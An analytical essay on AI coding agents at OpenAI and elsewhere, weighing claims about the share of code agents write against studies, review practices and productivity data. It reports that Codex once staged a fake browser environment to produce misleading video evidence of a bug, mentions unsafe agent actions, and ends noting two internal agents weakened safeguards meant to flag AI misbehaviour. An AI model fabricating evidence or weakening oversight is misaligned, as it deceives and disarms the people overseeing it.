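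The team estimated that the work took about a tenth of the time needed to write the code by hand. Nobody built the product by hand for comparison, so this is a guess by people who had chosen the method. The million lines of code are weak evidence for it, because a human team might have written far fewer. The number of users is better evidence, since it suggests that the product worked.

Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames less on the model than on a lack of the tools and structure it needed to work towards a large goal. When Codex failed, the engineers asked what was missing and had Codex build it, rather than writing the code themselves. They enabled Codex to start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser's developer tools, take screenshots and search the logs. Single runs often lasted more than six hours, frequently while the engineers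 slept.

They also imposed the kind of strict structure that companies usually put off until they have hundreds of engineers. Each part of the application had fixed layers, and code in one layer could use only certain others. They enforced this with linters, programs that check code against rules. The team wrote the linters' error messages as instructions, so an agent that broke a rule could see how to fix it.

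By February, a single request was enough for Codex to reproduce a bug, record a video of the failure, fix the code, record a second video of the application working, open a pull request, answer comments, and merge the change. It was supposed to call a person only when the task required judgment. According to Web Directions, people were mainly needed to cut release branches (setting the version of the code to be released) and to approve smoke tests (quick checks that the main functions work).

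| Step | Code OpenAI ships to the public | The experimental product |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to build | Person | Person |
| Write code and tests | Agent first, person if necessary | Agent only |
| First review | Codex | Codex, often several times |
| Second review | Person | Optional |
| Merge | A person is accountable | Often done by the agent |
| Release | Person | Person |

People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and over time the team passed almost all of the reviewing to agents. ZenML describes the arrangement more strictly, as a second rule against any human code review. Either version is hard to reconcile with the rule Brockman had written only days earlier. An engineer can accept responsibility for code she hasn't read, but she can't be said to understand it in the sense his rule required. The experiment produced an internal test version with a few outside testers,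 so a bad merge did limited damage. Lopopolo says the team's light checks before merging would be irresponsible where changes arrive slowly. He justifies them on the grounds that when agents produce far more code than people can look at, fixing a mistake slows the team less than waiting.

The main problem was that Codex copied whatever it found in the codebase, including the bad parts. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up after it, but they could not keep up with the agents. They then wrote down firm principles, such as using one shared helper instead of several copies, and had agents regularly search for violations and propose fixes. A person can review most of these fixes in under a minute.

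The lost Fridays show that the share of code agents write doesn't measure how much work is left for people. Agents wrote 100% of the code throughout that period, and people still had a day's work every week that a count of lines wouldn't include.

Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) adds that by the time a seventh engineer joined, new members were making the team faster within two weeks. New people usually slow a software team down at first because someone has to explain the code to them, but this team already had most of the explanations in files for the agents.

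Lopopolo warns against assuming that the method will work elsewhere without a similar investment, and he doesn't know whether a codebase like this will stay coherent over years. The team also started with an empty codebase, so the engineers could choose a structure that suited agents, which a bank with 30 years of code can't do. An article on Martin Fowler's website, also called *Harness Engineering*, draws the more modest lesson from the experiment that a good harness need not eliminate human input but should direct it to where it is most important.

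### ChatGPT's advertising product

Yang's account of the ChatGPT advertising product is a better test of the method, because advertisers pay for the product and its faults can cost them money. He presented it on 17 November 2026. The talk's title describes building a $100 million product in six weeks, but in his abstract (QCon San Francisco, 2026) he writes that the team brought the product to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks. Annual recurring revenue is what the product would earn in a year at its current rate. The revenue shows that OpenAI could sell advertising, and it is due at least as much to ChatGPT's enormous audience as to how the team wrote the code.

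Agents wrote all the code, but Yang reserves decisions about purpose, architecture, constraints and release for people. InfoQ's *Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI* (2026) lists the safeguards he described: layered testing, sandboxes and batched reviews of pull requests. Layered testing uses quick tests for small pieces of the program and slower ones for larger parts, which gives several chances to catch a mistake. A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can do little harm. Reviewing in batches lets an engineer concentrate on other work between sessions, but finished changes have to wait.

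Yang also reported problems with code slop and unsafe actions by agents. Slop can pass every test but make the code harder to change later, so a person or a tool has to judge the code's quality. An unsafe action, such as deleting live customer records, does its harm before there is any code to review, so preventing it requires limits on what the agent can access. Yang advised other companies to adopt agents gradually.

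His main example was making a slow part of the product respond faster without introducing errors. The team measured the existing speed, had agents look for the causes of delay and try improvements, then checked each one with speed measurements and tests. This is close to ideal work for an agent because success can be measured with a number. It resembles the job that Brockman's systems engineer handed over at bedtime. Neither example shows how well agents do on work where success can't be measured that way.

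Yang also warned against "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible for its own sake. He recommended paying for more computation only when checks showed that it sped up work, improved reliability or led to more accepted code, a standard that makes the share of code written by agents a poor target.

### Human attention as the scarce resource

Later in his conversation with Lin at AI Ascent, Brockman argued that human attention becomes the scarce resource when agents can do most of the work. As an example, he said Codex was dealing with one of his colleagues and escalated the matter to the colleague's manager after two minutes.

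The story is funny because no sensible employee would go to the manager after two minutes. A person has hardly had time to notice a message by then, though it is a long time for a program. The agent followed a reasonable procedure by going to the manager when a colleague was holding things up, but it didn't know the unwritten rule about how long it is polite to wait first. A team could add a waiting time to AGENTS.md, though it would probably think of this only after the first complaint.

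A more serious underlying problem is that an agent can ask a colleague for help with almost no effort or embarrassment for its owner, while the colleague still has to stop and answer. Normally, asking takes a little time and is somewhat embarrassing, which keeps the number of requests down. By August, Brockman had noticed that people at OpenAI disliked being contacted by a coworker's ChatGPT, even about work they would gladly have done if the coworker had asked directly.

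Agents also need attention from the engineers who run them. Lenny's Podcast's *Engineers are becoming sorcerers* (2026), a description of the interview with Wu, mentions engineers who often run 10 to 20 agents at once. If each agent needs input once an hour, the engineer has to respond every three to six minutes. Brockman told Stratechery that engineers were all becoming "higher-level managers", but few managers have 20 direct reports who each finish a task within a morning and need another.

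Lopopolo's experience supports the argument. His team called human time and attention its one truly scarce resource, and as the volume of code grew, the bottleneck became how much of the application people could check. The engineers built much of what came afterwards, including the videos and the searchable logs, to let Codex do checks that had previously needed a person. But attention is scarce partly because OpenAI prefers speed to asking for fewer changes and having people read all of them.

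### Whether people can read code as fast as agents write it

Lopopolo's experiment produced a million lines of code in 1,500 pull requests, or about 670 lines each. At the team's average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have roughly 2,300 new lines to review daily. Someone who carefully reads 400 lines an hour would need almost six hours to review them, leaving little time to decide what to build next. Review would actually take longer, because this estimate leaves out lines that agents changed or deleted.

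Lenny's Podcast also reports that OpenAI cut review times from 10–15 minutes to 2–3 minutes. Reviewing a pull request of the average size in Lopopolo's experiment in three minutes would mean reading nearly four lines a second, too fast for anyone to understand the code. Most pull requests elsewhere at OpenAI are probably much smaller, and a person can check a short bug fix properly in three minutes, especially if Codex has already pointed out the doubtful parts. For a large change, a reviewer would only have time to look at the description, the test results and Codex's comments.

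*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a post by Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, starts from the observation that the volume of code quickly exceeds what people can thoroughly oversee. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz said that people's ability to verify code has to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. She called the alternative the "oh no zone", in which people no longer have reliable control, and said that coding assistants put us there.

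### Testing or reading

The programmer Dan Luu thinks people worry too much about giving up human review. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, he draws on his first decade of work, at the chip company Centaur, where engineers did not review code by default. Instead, roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers relied on about 1,000 machines that ran tests day and night. Most of the machines generated new tests at random, and the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu estimates that ordinary software companies, which do review their code, ship bugs at perhaps a thousand times that rate, adjusted for company size.

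Random testing, or fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks that some rule always holds. At the online shop, the rule could be that the bill and the confirmation e-mail must show the same delivery charge. After the agent's first, incomplete fix, the two charges differ only on an order of exactly 50 euros. If the tester picks totals at random between 1 cent and 100 euros, each order has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being that amount. After 10,000 orders, there is about a 63% chance that the tester has found the bug, and after 100,000 it has almost certainly found it. A computer can do this within minutes, and nobody has to suspect beforehand that 50 euros is a special case.

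Luu reports that other people who tried his approach found bugs immediately, including some that Codex and Claude had missed when simply asked to look for bugs. One pair of programmers found faults in the major web browsers and in the specification of HTML, the language of web pages. Agents also make this kind of testing less work, because they can write the programs that generate the inputs. Unlike reading, the testing can grow with the amount of code, because a team that produces ten times as much code can rent ten times as many machines.

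Centaur is a favourable example, however. It had one test engineer for every designer, a ratio that hardly any software company would pay for, and Luu thinks this was probably the largest difference between Centaur and other firms. A processor also has a detailed specification, so a test can check a calculation against the right answer. Much of a website's behaviour is specified only by what somebody in the company wants.

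This is the best argument for having people read code, or at least discuss it. If the 50 euros are supposed to exclude tax, but both the bill and the e-mail include it, the two will agree on every order and the random tests will not catch the mistake. A colleague from sales who read the change might notice at once. Sottiaux holds a similar view, even though he expects machines to take over the search for bugs. He said that review was always also a way for colleagues to exchange information, and that people should focus on whether a change is worth making. He would prefer them to discuss that before anyone writes the code.

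Tests also don't measure how hard the code will be to change later, and the problems Lopopolo's engineers fixed on Fridays weren't failed tests. When an agent writes the tests, someone also has to check that they test the real program. Probably in the second half of 2025, Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several obviously wrong answers, it named a plausible change and produced a video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu was suspicious and tried it by hand. Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure, so the video wasn't evidence about the real program.

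Lopopolo's agents record the same sort of before-and-after videos to show that they have fixed a bug. His team's setup is better protected against faked results because the agent operates a real copy of the application, and newer models may be less likely to fake them. But the agent is still producing the evidence for its own work. A test that the agent can't write or alter would be stronger evidence.

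Some of Luu's work still gets human review too. At his current job he built a system that turns customers' complaints into pull requests, and a person reviews each one because the company works in the traditional way. So far the reviewers know of no case where the system "fixed" something that wasn't a bug.

OpenAI's practice of keeping human review for critical code is a compromise between the two positions, and it makes the amount of review manageable. If a fifth of the 2,300 daily lines in the earlier calculation were critical, an engineer could read them in a little over an hour and leave the rest to tests and Codex. But it is hard to identify which lines are critical. For example, the correction to the online shop's delivery rule changed a single character and looks too minor to need careful review, but it affects what customers pay.

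## What has been measured since

In June 2026, two months after Brockman's talk, OpenAI released *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a detailed study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of how people use Codex. It compares people with personal accounts, people with business accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. Four of the six authors work at OpenAI, and the other two contributed as paid contractors. As Constantin pointed out, every number in the study comes from the company that sells Codex.

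Johnston and colleagues used automated classifiers to sort requests by type of task and type of user, and did not read users' messages. For a small sample, the classifiers also estimated how long an experienced person would have needed without AI. In a check against some employees' job titles, the classifiers labeled over 90% of the engineers as developers. The researchers counted users, requests and tokens, but not lines of code, so their results are only indirect evidence about Brockman's estimate.

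### A minority of heavy users

The number of people using Codex each week rose more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put it at more than 5 million in early June. At least four fifths of those people were therefore not using Codex in a typical week at New Year, though some of them may already have been using Claude Code or another agent. Most of the growth in Codex use came after December 2025, the month in Brockman's claim.

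The figures for engineers are more informative. At companies where OpenAI had good data on job titles, the average engineer generated 26.8% of her output tokens through Codex in the four weeks to 11 June, and the rest through ChatGPT. Codex accounted for 88.3% of these engineers' combined output tokens. The numbers differ because many engineers didn't use Codex at all, while those who did generated far more text with it than their colleagues did with ChatGPT. The share of code that agents write for the average engineer may well differ from their share of all engineers' code in the same way.

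The average engineer's share had quintupled since the start of the year, so in January it was about 5%. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the typical programmer had just gone to 80%. But the data cover only OpenAI's two products, so an engineer who asked ChatGPT questions and had Claude Code write all her programs would count as 0%.

OpenAI's own engineers switched earlier. Codex accounted for more than half of their AI use by January and more than 90% of the average engineer's by March, the month Brockman had set as the deadline for turning to agents first. So even inside the company, much of the change came after December.

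A jump much like the one Brockman described happened at OpenAI in April, among employees who mostly don't program. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output tokens rose from about 20% early in the month to 75% within a month. The company was running training sessions and collecting feedback at the time. Colleagues can evidently change tools that fast when their employer pushes them to and usage is free. Programmers at thousands of different companies had no such common push in December, apart from the new models.

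### Bigger requests and several agents at once

Users also began making larger requests. In December 2025, 35.4% of active Codex users with personal accounts sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person an hour or more, and by May 70.2% did. The share who sent a request that would have taken more than a full working day rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. If people discovered in December that agents could take over large pieces of work, very few of these users were giving them such work yet.

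Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) noted that a model estimated the times, from a 0.1% sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. The measure also rises when people send more requests. If 1 request in 100 is a day's work, someone who sends 10 a month has about a 10% chance of sending at least one that large, and someone who sends 50 has about a 39% chance. Large requests count whether or not the agent finished them, because the model estimated only the size of the job.

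More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time at some point in a week. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as simultaneous if they worked in separate threads for more than 30 seconds, which is a lenient threshold. Even so, about two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two running at once, compared with 10.7% of OpenAI's workers. Among OpenAI's workers, 28.6% ran five or more at once. Johnston and colleagues say most outside users still do most of the work themselves. They didn't measure this, but the statement is notable because it comes from OpenAI, half a year after December 2025.

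### Why 50 times the output isn't 50 times the code

In June 2026 the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens as in November 2025. Output rose 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role and at least tenfold in every job function.

Output here means tokens (word fragments). Only some of them end up as code in a product, because an agent also produces tokens when it plans, issues commands, explains itself or writes drafts it later discards. An agent might generate 5,000 tokens to fix the online shop's 50-euro bug with a change of a few characters and a short test. If the programmer runs the request four times and keeps the best attempt, the count rises to 20,000, but the shop gets the same pull request and the share of its code written by agents stays the same.

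Token counts are also easy to inflate. In *Agentics / Tech Things*, theahura (2026) describes how Meta tied performance evaluations to token use and employees responded by using tokens on useless tasks. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff waste tokens on purpose, but they have no usage limit and little reason to save tokens.

A 50-fold rise also depends on a low starting point. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026) reports that the median researcher at OpenAI was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so this doesn't describe its software engineers. Still, these people wrote a lot of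 code at the company that makes Codex, and most had not reorganised their work around agents by January.

In its September report, OpenAI did not give the share of its own code that agents write. It reported that researchers were contributing code faster, but warned that the amount of code, though easy to count, is hard to interpret because its relation to research progress is uncertain.

### How often agents finish a research task

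On 18 November OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), this one subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It lists lines of code changed, a measure of volume, among the company's outputs. Press coverage focused mostly on its estimates of how often agents succeed. In October, agents completed without human intervention 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

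Success rates also differed by kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of the jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Inference and serving work seems close to that of Brockman's systems engineer, whose model optimised a program overnight in the spring. On these figures, that result was probably better than typical.

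OpenAI cautioned that the rise since March doesn't by itself show that the models improved, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of everything else, and monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of requests, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any change in the model.

Success is also difficult to judge. OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes for its September report and excluded tasks whose outcome was unclear. If 30 tasks in 100 clearly succeed, 35 clearly fail and 35 are uncertain, this method gives a success rate of 46%, though the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. OpenAI updated its method for the comparison of March and October, so the November rates aren't directly comparable with those in the September report.

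These percentages don't quite refute what Brockman told Kantrowitz about tasks. They cover AI research, which is harder to specify than most programming, and exclude tasks under two hours, where agents do best. They are also a poor measure of the share of code agents write, because an agent that needs one correction isn't counted as finishing without help, even though it may have written every line. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

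Researchers at OpenAI value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In interviews for the same report, researchers also complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment.

In October, OpenAI researchers' agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The figure measures running time, regardless of whether the agents were pursuing good ideas. When it was 3.1 in the summer, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that it showed how much work OpenAI was handing over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that the value of this usage at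 list prices had recently been growing at that rate. EconoTimes notes that switching to more expensive models can account for part of such a rise.

### Counts from outside OpenAI

In an update of 24 February, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models and studies their effects, mentioned that Claude Code was the author of about 4% of public commits on GitHub. This is a twentieth of Brockman's 80%, but the gap is smaller than it looks, because the figure covers only one agent and counts commits rather than lines of code. If each of Claude Code's commits contained ten times as many lines as the others, it would have written 29% of the lines. There would still have to be a great many commits by other agents, or by people who used an agent without saying so, to bring the total near 80%.

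A study by the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang fits Brockman's estimate better, at least for people who had adopted the tools. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) summarises their main result, which is that using AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but increased releases, the finished versions that programmers publish, by far less. If someone produces ten times as many lines and types no more than before, AI has written at least 90% of them. A share of 80% or more is therefore plausible for heavy users. The much smaller effect on releases suggests that most of the extra lines replaced other lines, went into unfinished work, or made programs longer without increasing their number.

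Anthropic's figures show a similar gap between how much code AI writes and how much work it leads. Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines the company merged in May, but it led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, according to The Rundown AI. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The 26% is rough because Anthropic weighted tasks by the time people spend on them and relied partly on Claude's ratings. The share was below 1% in February, when AI was already writing most of the company's code, by Anthropic's account.

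None of these counts compares the AI-written share of code in November 2025 with the share in January 2026, so they can neither show nor rule out a jump in December. METR's 4% describes a single point in time, and the factor of ten measures the effect of using AI rather than a change over time. METR does mention that agent use grew throughout 2025 among the open-source programmers it follows.

### What a high share of code does to working time

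Even if Brockman's 80% were exactly right, programmers wouldn't become five times as productive, because writing code is only part of their work. If it takes 30% of an engineer's time and agents remove 80% of that without adding other work, they save 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of her time. She then needs 76 hours for what used to take 100, so her output rises by a factor of 1/0.76, or about 1.32. If agents wrote all of her code, the factor would reach its maximum of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Using the 35% that Embiricos recalled instead of 30% changes the result for an 80% reduction only slightly, from 1.32 to 1.39.

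It is generous to assume that using agents takes none of the engineer's time. She used to spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and now spends 2.4. If she spends four extra hours explaining tasks to agents and reading what they wrote, her old week's work takes 34.4 hours and the gain shrinks to a factor of 1.16. If she spends 9.6 extra hours, she gains nothing, even though agents write most of her code.

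The calculation also understates the gain in one respect, because agents do more than write code. Johnston and colleagues found that people also have Codex explain existing code, check changes, manage applications and write documentation. OpenAI's September report gives evidence of this. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and a team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments because too few people came. If agents saved half of the engineer's other 70 hours as well as 24 hours of coding, she would need 41 hours instead of 100, and her output would rise 2.4-fold.

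It also assumes she does the same work as before. In May, METR distinguished between AI's effects on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work, and showed that the three can differ widely. Karpathy's video dashboard took 30 minutes instead of a weekend. If a weekend is 16 hours, he built it 32 times as fast. But if he would never have spent a weekend on it, the dashboard was worth less than a weekend to him, and he didn't save 15 and a half hours.

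### METR's trials

The best-known experiment on speed predates the change. Between February and June 2025, METR studied experienced open-source programmers and randomly assigned each of their tasks to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed it was speeding them up, according to *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026). The result is out of date as a measure of the tools, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, including the many from the winter of 2025.

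METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference, and METR called the data an unreliable signal. Posts that announced an 18% productivity gain did not mention these caveats.

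The experiment failed because programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that an agent could finish in two. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also made people less willing to take part.

If programmers keep a few tasks out of an experiment, researchers can miss most of the time AI saves. For example, if ten tasks each take 10 hours by hand, and with AI seven take 9 hours and three take 2 hours, the total falls from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the programmer leaves out those three tasks, researchers measure a saving of only 10%. For this reason, METR thought its estimates were probably too low, and that AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

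In early 2025, METR could pay experienced programmers to do half their tasks without AI. By the end of the year, a growing number turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing because they didn't want to work without it. These refusals support Brockman's general point that agents had become central to how some people program. They don't show that the change happened in December or that agents wrote 80% of the code, since people might also refuse to give up a tool that writes a third of it.

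METR has since tried other methods, including a May survey of 349 technical workers. Their median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, but METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. For an engineer doing the same work as before, a doubling would require agents to save half her time, which is more than she spends writing code in the calculation above.

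METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same problem, so nobody could hold back tasks. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot had no group without AI, so it measures progress during 2026 and not the total benefit of using an agent. The task also suited agents well, as did the speed work on ChatGPT's advertising product.

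METR also examined Anthropic from the inside. It found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, The Rundown AI reported. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, models were improving about twice as fast as before at a company where agents write more than 80% of the code. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the eightfold increase in merged code that Anthropic reports for its typical engineer.

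### Whole companies and the quality of the code

The Next Web compared Brockman's estimate with a paper published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research in February 2026. In its summary, 80% of companies that actively used AI reported no measurable effect on productivity. The two findings are compatible, because the paper is about companies' use of AI in general, while Brockman was talking about programmers, who are a small minority in most companies. If 5% of the staff are programmers and each becomes 1.3 times as productive, the company's output rises by about 1.5%, which an executive could easily miss. A paper published in February could also have captured very little of what people did with models released between mid-November and mid-December. The Next Web's other example, an MIT study that found no return from 95% of corporate AI pilots, is even older, from 2025.

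There is less evidence on quality than on speed. Some of METR's participants said that their AI-assisted code differed from their handwritten code in quality, documentation or testing, so the trial's time comparisons don't always cover equivalent work. Baumann and colleagues, cited by Johnston and colleagues, collected real sessions between coding agents and open-source programmers and found that the programmers often had to correct the agents. Those corrections take time, but they usually happen before the code is merged, so they may not show up in the finished code or in the share of it that agents wrote.

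According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. If they did so by editing code, those edits would be included in a count of lines written by agents, like any others.
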